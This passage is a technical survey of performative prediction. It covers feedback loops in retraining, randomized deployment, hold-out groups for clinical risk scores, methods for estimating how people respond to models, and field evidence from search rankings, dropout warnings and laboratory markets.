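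Under the older conditions, the developer can stop randomizing once the mixture is known. Farina and Perdomo show that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the mixture gives a single model with the same bound on its stability gap. The number of deployments also does not rise as ρ approaches 1, where repeated retraining becomes very slow. Part of this advantage comes from using the stability gap as the measure, because it counts only errors visible in the model's own data. In the one-number loop with s = 1 and b = 0.9, a model that predicts 5 has a gap of 0.25, although the loop's stable value is 10.

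### What a stable mixture leaves open

A stable mixture can have a very high loss. One example is the runaway loop with s = 1 and b = 1.5, with predictions limited to between −10 and 10 because the theorem requires a bounded range. A no-regret learner that starts at 0 climbs to 10 and stays there, while outcomes average 16. No permitted model fits those outcomes better, so the mixture counts as stable even though its average squared error is at least 36. Predictions of −2 would match average outcomes exactly. Farina and Perdomo suggest that their theorem helps explain why common training methods do not produce runaway loops. In this loop, however, the limit on predictions stops the runaway, and the theorem applies only after predictions have reached 10 and the error is already large.

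A low loss does not guarantee good results for people either. In the school example, the limiting mixture has the lowest possible performative risk, yet half of the students drop out. Predicting 1 for everyone would keep them all in school, even though every prediction would be wrong.

The newest model may also be unfit to deploy alone. Half of the models in the school's sequence predict exactly 1/2, and if the school kept only one of those, every student would drop out and the alternation would begin again at the next refit. The school has to keep choosing models at random, so two identical students can be treated differently. The theorem also assumes that each student responds to the prediction actually made. If people respond to the whole history of models, Farina and Perdomo prove only that no single model would have done better over the sequence as it happened. Replaying those models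 in a random order could produce different data.

Several services can influence the same data, as navigation apps do. An earlier guarantee for this case required the square root of the sum of the services' squared ρ values to be below 1. Four services with ρ = 0.5 each do not meet that condition. Farina and Perdomo do not need this condition, but their mixture is over joint histories, so all the services would have to draw the same past round. Competitors have little reason to coordinate like that.

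These results do not cover most neural networks, because the networks' losses are not convex in the parameters. The follow-up paper gives a non-convex loss, 1 − (z − θ)² for an outcome z and a prediction θ, for which every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4.

### Random patrols and the policing model

Every model in a stable mixture has shaped the data used to judge it. Randomizing what is deployed can also provide evidence that the loop would otherwise hide. A service might need such evidence in predictive policing, for example, because officers discover crime only where they patrol.

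Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled a city with two areas and one officer. An urn holds red balls for one area and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and returns the ball, adding another of the same colour if the patrol discovers a crime. Each colour's share of the balls is the model's current estimate of where crime occurs. In this setup, the officer discovers crime at its true rate in either area.

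Even when both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols between them is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of patrols in the area with the higher rate tends to 100% with certainty.

That takeover can be extremely slow. On average, by the time the count for the 10% area has grown tenfold, the count for the 11% area has grown 12.6-fold. If the two counts started equal and fairly large, the 11% area would receive 90% of patrols only after the 10% area's count had grown about 3.5 billion-fold. Over any realistic period, biased initial records would matter more than the small difference in rates. A system that discards old records can end up sending every patrol to one area much sooner, because an area whose records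 have all expired gets no more patrols.

Reports from residents limit the distortion because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both track the true rates, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the second area 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. The effect is larger when the rates differ more. The calculation depends on residents of both areas being equally likely to report a crime.

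The proposed correction is to discard some discoveries. If officers patrol area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. New records then enter in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 × A's crime rate and 0.1 × 0.9 × B's crime rate, so the patrol frequencies cancel. Weighting each record by the inverse of the patrol frequency has the same effect without discarding data, and survey statisticians have used this method since Horvitz and Thompson described it in 1952. Both methods work only if every area keeps some chance of a patrol, because an area that officers never visit produces no records.

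Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on simulated crime in Oakland, using data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled in 2016. The busiest area began with 609 recorded incidents and a comparison area with 7, but estimated drug use implied much closer rates of 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Patrols in proportion to these rates would put 61% of officers in the busiest area. In 1,000 runs, with each ball having a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the ordinary urn eventually sent all patrols to the busiest area, while the corrected urn appeared to settle at 61%.

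They also filtered the data going into an implementation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, without changing the system itself. Over 300 simulated years, the uncorrected predictions varied wildly between runs, while the corrected ones were still noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio. The simulations assume that recorded crime follows true crime once patrol frequency is accounted for. If officers record the same behaviour more often in one area than in another, the correction will preserve that bias.

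### Random recommendations

A recommender can collect similar evidence by filling a few of its slots at random and recording each item's chance of appearing. This also restores the condition in Hardt's analysis that every kind of item keeps appearing. The loss in clicks can be small, but the recommender collects little evidence per item.

Suppose a platform makes a million recommendations a day, draws 1% of them at random from a catalogue of 1,000 videos, and finds that random videos get half as many clicks as chosen ones. The platform loses 0.5% of its clicks. Each video gets ten random displays a day, so if its true click rate is 5%, estimating that rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points takes 100 days. With 100,000 videos, the same estimate would take 27 years. The platform would then have to concentrate its random displays on new or uncertain videos, or pool evidence across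 similar ones.

The random displays also need extra weight in training. If they make up 1% of the training data and get no extra weight, they lower a feedback strength of 1.5 only to 1.485, and the loop still diverges. If the platform trains only on them, the deployed model no longer affects the training data and the loop disappears.

### Hold-out groups for clinical risk scores

Doctors often need to know what a patient's risk would be if no one acted on the score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, with doctors treating more intensively as the score rises. A retrained score could settle at around 30%, because that prediction prompts a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The score is stable and accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than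 the untreated risk of 50% would justify.

One remedy, which Liley and colleagues suggested briefly in 2021, is to withhold the score from a random group of patients shortly before each update. Doctors treat this group according to their usual practice, and the developer fits the next score only to the group's outcomes. In the one-number loop, the new model then equals s whatever the old model predicted, so the feedback strength is zero. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't serve as the hold-out group, because the score influenced who went untreated.

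The size of the group involves a trade-off, since held-out patients lose the benefit of the score, but a score fitted to too few of them serves everyone else badly. With N patients in total and n held out, the expected cost is

k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was fitted to n others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that a best size exists if more data always improve the score, with diminishing returns, and if a good enough score beats usual practice.

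They applied the formula to ASPRE, a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, or 400,000 pregnancies per cycle. The best hold-out group had 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 pre-eclampsia cases expected over the five years. A second estimation method, which assumed less about how accuracy improves with data, gave a group of 13,313 women and nearly the same number of cases.

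The paper gives two slightly different estimates of the risk without a score, which imply between 8,800 and 9,400 cases if no woman were given a score. On these estimates, the hold-out group would have roughly 17 to 32 extra cases, and the score would prevent about 600 to 1,200 overall. This is more a worked example than a recommendation for hospitals, because the researchers lacked the original ASPRE data and estimated the effect of sample size from synthetic data. They advise erring toward a larger group, since the expected harm rises gradually above the best size but can rise steeply below it.

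Larger populations can hold out a smaller share of patients. If the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the hold-out group, the best group size grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many patients need a group only twice as large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare the total harm under different update policies when the true risks drift at random over time. If a developer never updates the score, or updates it on patients it has already influenced, total harm grows at least in proportion to the population, N. With hold-out groups and more frequent updates as the population grows, it can grow as N^(2/3), so eight times as many patients bring only four times the harm. The proof assumes that harm is proportional to the score's squared error.

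The ethical objection to a hold-out group is that some patients go without help so that later patients benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternative is a biased score for everybody. They concede that a hold-out group cannot be used where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable, and they find it easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where usual care works well and mistakes are rarely grave. Doctors can also undermine the method by learning how the score behaves and applying what they learn to held-out patients. Assigning each doctor to only one of the two groups would reduce this.

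### Sampling outputs instead of giving the likeliest one

In some loops, the model's outputs become training examples. Suppose 60% of people would label a certain kind of photograph "lake" and 40% would label it "pond", and half of each round's training labels come from the latest model. If the model always chooses the most likely label, it labels every such photograph "lake", so the next training set is 80% "lake" and stays that way in later rounds. If the model instead samples its labels, choosing "lake" 60% of the time, the share stays at 60%.

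Always giving the most likely label can also make an early mistake permanent. If the first model wrongly estimates the share of "lake" at 45%, it labels every such photograph "pond". The next training set then contains 30% "lake", so the next model also labels them all "pond", and the share stays at 30%. If the model sampled its labels instead, the next training set would contain 52.5% "lake", and each later round would halve the remaining error.

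In *Data Feedback Loops* (2023), Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto added models' outputs to the data that trained later models. They tested this on image classification, language generation and visual role labelling, which identifies who is doing what in a picture. Models whose outputs behaved like samples from their training data amplified biases less, and the researchers proposed a way to make unstable systems behave more like samplers.

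Sampling keeps retraining from amplifying a mistake, but, as Hardt's later analysis of language models showed, correcting one still takes fresh human data.

Many services sample in a way that still favours likely outputs, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. A temperature of 1 gives plain sampling, while values near 0 almost always give the likeliest output. For two options, a temperature of τ multiplies the log-odds by 1/τ. If a model trains only on its own output, the feedback strength on the log-odds scale is therefore 1/τ, and any temperature below 1 makes the more common option's share grow each round towards 100%. At 0.8, an option that starts at 60% reaches 78% after five rounds and 98% after ten. If half of each round's data are fresh human text, the share settles at about 63%, but if only a tenth are fresh, it rises to 92%.

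Sampling makes individual answers less accurate. In the photograph example, the most likely label matches a randomly chosen person's answer 60% of the time, and a sampled label matches it 52% of the time. A developer who controls the training records can avoid this loss by showing users the most likely label and storing a separately sampled one for retraining. This no longer works once users publish the outputs and someone collects them from the web to train a later model.

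## The case for estimating the response before updating

Experiments with randomized models can show how people respond to different predictions. Advocates of estimating the response want developers to use this evidence before each update. Other forms of damping limit how much the model changes after a shift in the data, but the developer could often have predicted that shift. They also aim for a stable point or a stable mixture, even though another model may have a lower performative risk. A developer who knows the distribution map, even roughly, can estimate a model's performative risk before deploying it.

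### The slope that retraining leaves out

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) illustrates the problem with a retailer's prices. In a simplified version, a shop sells 10 − 2p units a week at price p. If the shop treats last week's sales as fixed, a higher price always appears to bring in more revenue, so gradual updates keep raising the price until it reaches 5 and nobody buys. Revenue is actually p·(10 − 2p), which peaks at 12.5 when the price is 2.5. In the paper's simulation with five goods, full retraining left every price at the permitted maximum, and ordinary gradient steps settled on prices that earned less than the optimum, while a method that accounted for the fall in demand found the best prices.

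The slope of the performative risk has two parts:

E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ)·∇log p_θ(z)].

Here ℓ is the loss, p_θ is the probability density of the data under model θ, and both averages are over the data that θ produces. Ordinary retraining holds the data fixed and brings the left-hand average to zero. It leaves out the right-hand average, which arises because the data changes when the model does.

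In the coin example, where the forecast adds εθX to the coin's bias, the part of the risk's slope that retraining leaves out is −2εθ. At the stable point of 0.267, the retraining part is zero but the missing part is −0.133, so raising θ would still lower the risk. At the optimum of 0.4, the retraining part is 0.2 and the missing part is −0.2, so they cancel. Following this slope means steering people, and whether a developer should do that is a separate question from how to estimate the slope.

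The missing part also matters for stability. In the one-number loop, the ordinary slope of half the squared error is (1 − b)·(m − m*), where m* is the stable point. Adding the missing part multiplies this by 1 − b, which gives (1 − b)²·(m − m*). Because the square is positive for any b other than 1, small enough steps down the full slope approach m* even when b is above 1. Smaller ordinary steps and longer waits can't stabilize the loop in that case. With b = 1.5 and a step size of 1, the model's distance from m* = −2 shrinks by a quarter each round, with no need for a reference model. The developer needs an estimate of b that is on the correct side of 1, or every step will go the wrong way.

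### What two retrainings reveal

Hardt shows that two rounds of ordinary retraining are enough to recover b when averages are exact. If the successive models are m₀, m₁ and m₂, then

b = (m₂ − m₁)/(m₁ − m₀) and s = m₁ − b·m₀.

Suppose retraining takes a model from 0 to 1 and then to −0.5. The changes are 1 and −1.5, so their ratio, b, is −1.5, and s is 1. The stable point is s/(1 − b) = 0.4, and the developer can deploy it at once instead of letting the swings grow. If retraining includes a penalty of weight w toward zero, the ratio of the changes is b/(1 + w), so the developer multiplies it by 1 + w to recover b.

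If each video on a platform has its own b, the developer can do the calculation separately for each one. If the model's parameters influence one another, the developer needs to observe changes in as many independent directions as there are parameters. Changes from outside the loop can also distort the result. If s rises from 1 to 1.5 before the second retraining, the successive models are 0, 1 and 0. The formula then gives b = −1 and a stable point of 0.5, but the true stable point is now 0.6.

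Sampling noise also adds error. Suppose each average outcome has a standard error of 0.01, as it would with 10,000 observations whose standard deviation is 1. The estimate of b then has a standard error of 0.014 divided by the distance the model moved. In the example above, the model first moved by 1, so the jump lands within about 0.003 of 0.4. If b were 0.9, the stable point would be 10, but with the same noise, estimates of it would typically range from about 9 to 12, because the formula divides by 1 − b.

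A smaller step makes the estimate of b less precise. With a step of 0.1, the model moves a tenth as far and the standard error rises to 0.14. If b is 0.9, the estimate exceeds 1 about one time in four, which gives the calculated stable point the wrong sign. With a step of 0.01, the standard error is 1.4, so even when b is −1.5, the developer would mistake self-defeating feedback for self-reinforcing feedback about one time in seven. With a step one-tenth the size, the developer needs a hundred times as many observations for the same precision.

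### Performative gradient descent

Izzo and colleagues' method, performative gradient descent, uses similar comparisons between past models to estimate the missing part of the slope in every round.

1. Assume that the data follow a distribution of known shape, such as a normal distribution, whose parameters depend on the deployed model in some unknown way.
2. Deploy several models using ordinary gradient steps. After each deployment, estimate the distribution's parameters, such as its mean.
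3. Compare the changes in these estimates with the changes in the model to find how fast the distribution moves. This takes at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters.
4. Use the result to calculate the missing part of the slope, add it to the ordinary gradient, take a step, and return to step 3 with the new data.

The comparison in step 3 can give the wrong rate of response because a short move magnifies measurement error, or because the rate may change over a long move. Suppose each estimate of the mean is off by at most δ, the model moves by a distance Δ, and the mean's rate of response changes by at most M per unit of movement. The estimated rate is then off by at most 2δ/Δ + MΔ/2. With δ = 0.01 and M = 1, this bound is lowest at Δ = 0.2, where it is 0.2. At Δ = 0.02, it is 1.01.

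This causes a problem near the optimum, where the slope is small and the steps become short just when the developer needs a precise estimate. In the convergence proof, the method therefore stops once the estimated slope falls below a threshold proportional to δ^(1/5). Before then, the squared slope shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T deployments. Ignoring constants, progress ends after roughly δ^(−4/5) deployments, or about 40 when δ is 0.01. The proof covers a model with one parameter, normally distributed data with fixed variance, and a convex performative risk.

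In a simulation of spammers who altered their messages to get past a filter, the method's performative risk was about 9% lower than that of ordinary gradient steps. In a simulated regression where the stable point was far from the optimum, its risk was less than a tenth of theirs. Both tests favour the method because the simulated data had the normal distributions it assumes.

A developer can make the response easier to measure by deliberately varying the model. In the one-number loop with b = −1.5 and outcomes whose variance is 1, moving the prediction 0.1 away from the stable point raises the average squared error from 1 to about 1.06. Moving it only 0.01 raises the error a hundredth as much, but the developer then needs a hundred times as many observations to estimate the response with the same precision, so the total extra loss is the same. Smaller changes spread that loss over more people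 and limit the harm to each, but they also make learning slower.

### Learning the response first

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, separate learning the response from choosing the model. They assume that deploying a model with parameters θ shifts every data point by μθ, where μ is an unknown matrix. The resulting distributions form a location family.

The developer first deploys n randomly chosen models and collects one observation from each. A least-squares regression of the observations on the models' parameters gives an estimate of μ. The developer then collects another n observations under a model whose parameters are all zero, which adds no shift. The developer can predict the data any other model would produce by adding that model's estimated shift to these baseline observations, and can then search for the model with the lowest predicted risk without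 further deployments.

If the model has d parameters and the data have about d dimensions, the method needs a number of observations proportional to d/Δ to bring the performative risk within Δ of the minimum. With 10 parameters and a Δ of 0.01, d/Δ is 1,000. The guarantee also requires a smooth, strongly convex loss.

Miller and colleagues tested the two-stage method on the simulated loan applicants of Perdomo and colleagues, whose response fits a location family exactly. With very weak feedback (ε = 0.0001), a few thousand observations were enough, and the method was much more accurate than greedy or lazy deployment. They interpret this as evidence that stable points perform much worse than optima. But feedback this weak barely shifts the data unless the model's parameters are very large, so part of the difference may reflect how far each method had got in training. The result with strong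 feedback (ε = 100) is more informative. The two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, while greedy and lazy deployment hardly improved after 10,000 observations.

The first n observations are hard to collect in practice because each comes from a different random model. A platform that deploys a few dozen models a year could collect them only by showing different models to different people at the same time. That works if each person responds to the model they encounter, but not if people respond to what they hear about the service as a whole. Many of the random models would also be poor.

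### Comparing losses without a response model

Derivative-free search requires no theory of how people respond. The developer deploys slightly altered versions of a model and compares their average losses. Each loss includes the effect of the response, so the comparison measures the full slope of the loss.

For example, a developer at the coin's stable point of 0.267 could try models at 0.167 and 0.367. Their losses are 0.197 and 0.171, and dividing the difference by the distance between the models gives the full slope of −0.133. The developer needs about 620 flips under each model for the difference in losses to be twice its standard error. Trying 0.257 and 0.277 instead would take about 57,000 flips each, so small changes need far more data here too.

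The version that Miller and colleagues tested changes all the parameters at once in a random direction. One trial gives little information about the slope in other directions, so the required data grow quickly with the size of the model. Derivative-free methods need a number of observations proportional to d²/Δ², or a million for d = 10 parameters and a target of Δ = 0.01. In the credit simulation, the search hadn't fully converged after a million observations at ε = 0.0001. At ε = 100, extensive tuning did not produce a useful model.

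A search that only moves downhill may also stop at a model that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. This cannot happen if the performative risk is convex. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex when ρ is at most 1/2, half the threshold for repeated retraining, and the data meet a further condition. The condition is that, for any two models and a third partway between them, no model has a higher average loss on the third model's data than on the corresponding mixture of data from the other two.

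For some location families, the risk is convex however strong the feedback is. One example is an election forecast in which predicting a large margin keeps voters home and shifts the actual margin in proportion to the model's parameters.

### When the response model is wrong

The main objection to modelling the response is that people rarely behave as the response model predicts. If the response model is wrong, the developer optimises the deployed model for a population that doesn't exist. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2024) accept that the response model will usually be wrong and ask whether it can still be worth using.

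Plug-in optimization generalizes the two-stage method. The developer deploys a range of models, chooses a family of distribution maps with a few adjustable parameters, fits those parameters to the data, and finds the model with the lowest risk under the fitted map. Lin and Zrnic prove that the resulting excess risk is at most twice the sum of two errors. The statistical error comes from limited data and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n under regularity conditions. The misspecification error, which does not shrink with more data, is the largest gap, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk under the best map in the family.

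One of their examples is a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast θ, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose this chance is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ², but the developer assumes it is 0.5 + βθ. With plenty of data from evenly spread forecasts, the best fit is β = 0.25. The developer then calculates an optimal forecast of 0.75, when the true optimum is 1.

| Forecast | Chance of heads | Average squared error |
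|---|---|---|
| 0.649 (stable point) | 0.649 | 0.228 |
| 0.75 (fitted response) | 0.688 | 0.219 |
| 1 (true optimum) | 0.8 | 0.200 |

The wrong response model does better than the stable point but leaves an excess risk of 0.019, within the general bound of 0.1 in this case. Checking the deployed forecast would not expose the error, because at 0.75 the fitted map happens to predict the chance of heads exactly. The developer would have to try a forecast near 1, where the map predicts 75% heads and the coin lands heads 80% of the time.

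More data would make the developer more confident without correcting the mistake. Lin and Zrnic guarantee that the fitted parameters are, with high probability, close to the best values within the chosen family. A narrow confidence interval around β = 0.25 therefore doesn't show whether the response is a straight line.

A biased answer can still be better than searching without a response model, because that search can be very slow. Lin and Zrnic compare their method with a bandit algorithm by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022), which learns which models perform well by trying them out and does not require a convex risk. With n observations and d model parameters, the bandit algorithm's excess risk shrinks only as n^(−1/(d+1)). The table gives the number of observations that each method's rate implies for a model with 10 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors and assuming that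 the plug-in response map also has 10 parameters.

| Method | Excess risk of 0.1 | Excess risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, correct location family | 100 | 1,000 |
| Plug-in, statistical error only | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Derivative-free search, convex risk | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Bandit algorithm, no convexity needed | 10¹¹ | 10²² |

With a million observations, these rates give an excess risk of about 0.28 for the bandit algorithm and 0.01 for derivative-free search. The plug-in method's statistical error is about 0.003. If misspecification adds 0.05, the plug-in method is still far better than the bandit algorithm but worse than derivative-free search when the risk is convex. The case for using a misspecified response model is therefore strongest when the risk may not be convex or observations are scarce.

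In one set of Lin and Zrnic's simulations, the true response had a quadratic term that the fitted linear map left out. The plug-in method's excess risk fell quickly, then levelled off at a value that reflected the size of the missing term. The excess risk of derivative-free search and performative gradient descent fell slowly.

The bound also covers populations in which only some people behave as modelled. If 5% act arbitrarily and no single loss exceeds 1 in size, the lasting excess risk is at most 0.2. However, an average can hide concentrated harm, and Lin and Zrnic warn that a coarse response model may represent some demographic groups badly. A more flexible family of models, such as neural networks, could reduce the misspecification error but would need more data. A developer who knows very little about the response has no good basis for choosing a family.

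### Predicting where a slow response will settle

When people take time to react, a developer can estimate where the data will settle instead of waiting. In the gradual-response loop used earlier to compare waiting times, a share q of the remaining response occurs each round. The average outcome is therefore (1 − q) times the previous outcome plus q·(s + b·m). With b = −1.5 and q = 0.1, a regression of outcomes on the deployed model and the previous outcome gives coefficients of −0.15 and 0.9. The long-run feedback strength is −0.15/(1 − 0.9), or −1.5. A developer who looked only at the immediate change would conclude that the feedback was a tenth as strong.

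Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, build this calculation into performative gradient descent. They estimate both effects from recent rounds, calculate the long-run response, and use it to compute the missing part of the slope. They also add a small random change to each update so that past models differ enough for the response to be estimated. The proof requires these changes, but the researchers report that developers can often omit them in practice.

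In one simulation, the response took 64 rounds to become 99% complete, but each method had only 50 deployments. The new method still came close to the optimum. Performative gradient descent and derivative-free search, which had to either wait for the data to settle or use it before it did, performed worse as the response slowed. In a spam simulation, the new method found the optimum in six deployments, while ordinary gradient steps settled at a loss about 10% higher.

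Estimating the response first makes the update more sensitive to error. In the example above, if the developer estimates the coefficient on the previous outcome as 0.92 instead of 0.9, the calculated feedback strength changes from −1.5 to −1.9. The guaranteed rate of convergence is also slow. Apart from measurement error, the squared slope falls in proportion to T^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many deployments.

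Estimating the response to a large model does not always require a large experiment. People often respond to a credit score or a displayed probability without knowing anything about the model's parameters. Izzo and colleagues show that if the response depends only on a few such numbers, the developer can estimate how people respond to them and directly calculate how the numbers depend on the parameters. In their simulation with a single score, this made convergence faster and more accurate.

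### Learning which action people choose

In *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025) simplify the problem further by assuming that a model changes the data only by changing which of a few actions people take. They call this a reverse causal model.

The running example is an employer who hires everyone whose test score exceeds a threshold. Workers decide whether to acquire a skill, which costs some of them more than others. If 80% of skilled workers and 30% of unskilled workers would pass, becoming skilled raises a worker's chance of a job by 50 percentage points, so everyone whose cost is below half the wage acquires the skill. Workers have little reason to do so when the threshold is so low that nearly everyone passes or so high that hardly anyone does.

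The employer tries several thresholds and records the share of workers who become skilled at each. A monotone regression then fits a curve that may have any shape as long as the share never falls when the incentive rises. This avoids the straight-line assumption that caused the error in the coin example. If the employer misjudges the value of a job to workers, the fitted cost curve can compensate for the mistake, provided the share still rises with the assumed incentive.

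The employer must already know the score distributions of skilled and unskilled workers, and these must not change with the threshold. If a higher threshold leads unskilled workers to pay for coaching that raises their scores without teaching them the skill, the method attributes the change in scores to the wrong cause.

Bracale and colleagues prove that the fitted curve approaches the true one over nearly the whole range of incentives, a stronger guarantee than accuracy at a single threshold. For a fairly smooth curve, the largest error shrinks about as fast as the cube root of (log n)/n, where n is the number of observations, so reducing it tenfold takes more than a thousand times as many observations. The observed share of workers who invest is noisiest where about half of them do, so Bracale and colleagues recommend trying more thresholds that produce incentives in that region.

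They also propose a schedule for experimenting, which divides deployments into episodes, each twice as long as the last. In each episode, the employer first tries varied thresholds and then uses the best threshold under the fitted curve. With the cube-root rate, they recommend about 1,000 trials in an episode of 10,000 deployments. The average excess risk per deployment then falls roughly in proportion to M^(−1/4) over M deployments, whatever the number of parameters in the model. The corresponding exponent for Jagadeesan and colleagues' bandit algorithm is −1/12 in the worst case for a model with 10 parameters.

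## How strong the feedback is in real systems, and in which direction

A developer who knew the feedback strength b could rule out most of these methods. If b is between −0.5 and 0.5, full retraining at least halves the error every round, so damping adds little. If b is −1 or lower, smaller steps make the loop converge. If b is 1 or higher, smaller steps can't make it converge, and the developer needs a fixed reference, data that the model did not influence, or an estimate of the response. Advocates disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Hardt starts from video recommendations, where strong self-reinforcing feedback is plausible, while the case for small steps started from travel-time forecasts, where the feedback is self-defeating.

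Measuring b requires evidence of both how people respond to a model and how retraining on the resulting data changes that model. The two field studies below measured only how people responded.

### Search rankings and clicks

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much a search result's position affects its clicks. They built a Chrome extension that rearranged results on participants' own computers, so they did not need access to the search engine's algorithm. After each search, the extension hid the page, applied a randomly chosen arrangement and revealed the page within about 40 milliseconds. Some arrangements swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes.

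Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99% of them on Google. Moving Google's top result to second place lowered its click rate from 43% to 24%, a 44% drop. Moving it to third place lowered the rate by 27 percentage points. On searches where Google normally displayed a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it moved down one place and the ads and boxes were added.

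The feedback is clearly self-reinforcing, but these figures do not give a single value of b, because rankings change in jumps. Suppose a ranker scores each result by its predicted click rate. Lowering the top result's score has no effect on its clicks until another result overtakes it, and then its click rate drops by 19 points. If the score had to fall by 10 points first, the click rate moved 1.9 times as far as the prediction, compared with about 0.5 times as far if the score had to fall by 40 points. Feedback is therefore strong between closely matched results and weak for a result far ahead of the others.

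In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings were close to stable, so a ranker retrained on such clicks would tend to keep whatever order it started with. However, Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there. The randomized clicks therefore contain some evidence of relevance, whereas clicks from a single fixed ranking mix relevance with the effect of position.

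The researchers recruited participants personally, so the sample may not represent all users. But in its antitrust case over Google's shopping service, the European Commission reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the UK. A greater limitation is that Google did not retrain its ranker on the rearranged pages. The researchers also assumed that rearranging the results of one search does not affect a person's later searches, so the experiment can't reveal slow changes in habits.

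### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

A dropout warning should produce self-defeating feedback if schools respond by helping the student. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, looked for this effect in the state's Dropout Early Warning System. Each year, the system estimated the probability that each student in grades 5 to 8 would graduate from high school on time, and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk.

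The label depended on whether the estimate, adjusted for uncertainty, fell above or below 0.785. Students just above and just below a cutoff should be almost identical apart from their labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff measures the effect of the label. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

| Change of label | Students near the cutoff | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
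|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both estimates point toward self-defeating feedback, but their intervals include zero. Farina and Perdomo cite the study as empirical evidence of a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff, which is a firmer conclusion than these intervals support. Schools may also have done little with the labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record which interventions followed.

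Even if the estimates are correct, the average feedback was weak. The study covers about 215,000 students, and those in the table had adjusted scores within 0.01 of a cutoff. Lowering every score by 0.01 would therefore move about 940 students from moderate to high risk and 1,370 from low to moderate. At the estimated effects, about 75 more students would graduate, so a one-point fall in the predictions would raise the graduation rate by 0.035 points, making b roughly −0.035. At the upper ends of both confidence intervals, b would be about −0.1, and full retraining would still remove nine tenths of an error each round.

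The response is concentrated at the cutoffs, which the average doesn't show. A group of similar students near a cutoff could change labels each time the state retrained the model, like the students in the earlier example whose predictions alternated between 0 and 1. But if the label changes their graduation rate by only five points, accurate retraining would move their predictions by about five points.

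The loop was also very slow, because the developers had to wait for students to finish high school. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The first available scores date from 2013–14. If the lag was the same in other years, the 2022–23 model would have been the first trained entirely on students with scores. The system closed in 2023.

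### Markets with a known feedback strength

Laboratory markets show how people learn when the experimenter sets the feedback strength. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) compared markets that differed in the sign of the feedback. Participants repeatedly forecast a price and earned money for accuracy. An earlier working paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), reports that the experiment had 78 participants in 13 markets of six.

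Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, gives the pricing rules for the two markets. Apart from a little noise, the price was 60 plus 20/21 of the gap between the average forecast and 60 in one market, and 60 minus the same amount in the other. In the one-number loop, b is therefore 0.952 for the first market and −0.952 for the second, and the stable price is 60 in both. If everyone had predicted the previous price, an error in either market would have taken 48 periods to shrink tenfold.

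The participants did much better than this under negative feedback, where the price settled near 60 after about ten periods. Under positive feedback, they agreed on a price of around 30 within two or three periods, and the market price then oscillated slowly around 60. This is partly because mistakes are easier to see under negative feedback. An average forecast of 30 produces a price of 88.6 under negative feedback but 31.4 under positive feedback, which makes the forecast look nearly right.

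Hommes explains the results with a model in which people switch to whichever simple forecasting rule has worked best. Under negative feedback, that rule was adaptive expectations, the economists' version of a damped update. Under positive feedback, rules that extrapolate the recent trend did well and amplified the oscillations. For example, if everyone predicts the last price plus its full last change, then with b = 0.952 the price cycles around 60 about every 29 periods, and the cycles shrink by only about 2% per period. With b = −0.952, the error more than doubles each period, so forecasters would soon abandon the rule. Retraining a model that uses recent trends as inputs could create similar cycles, even with b below 1.

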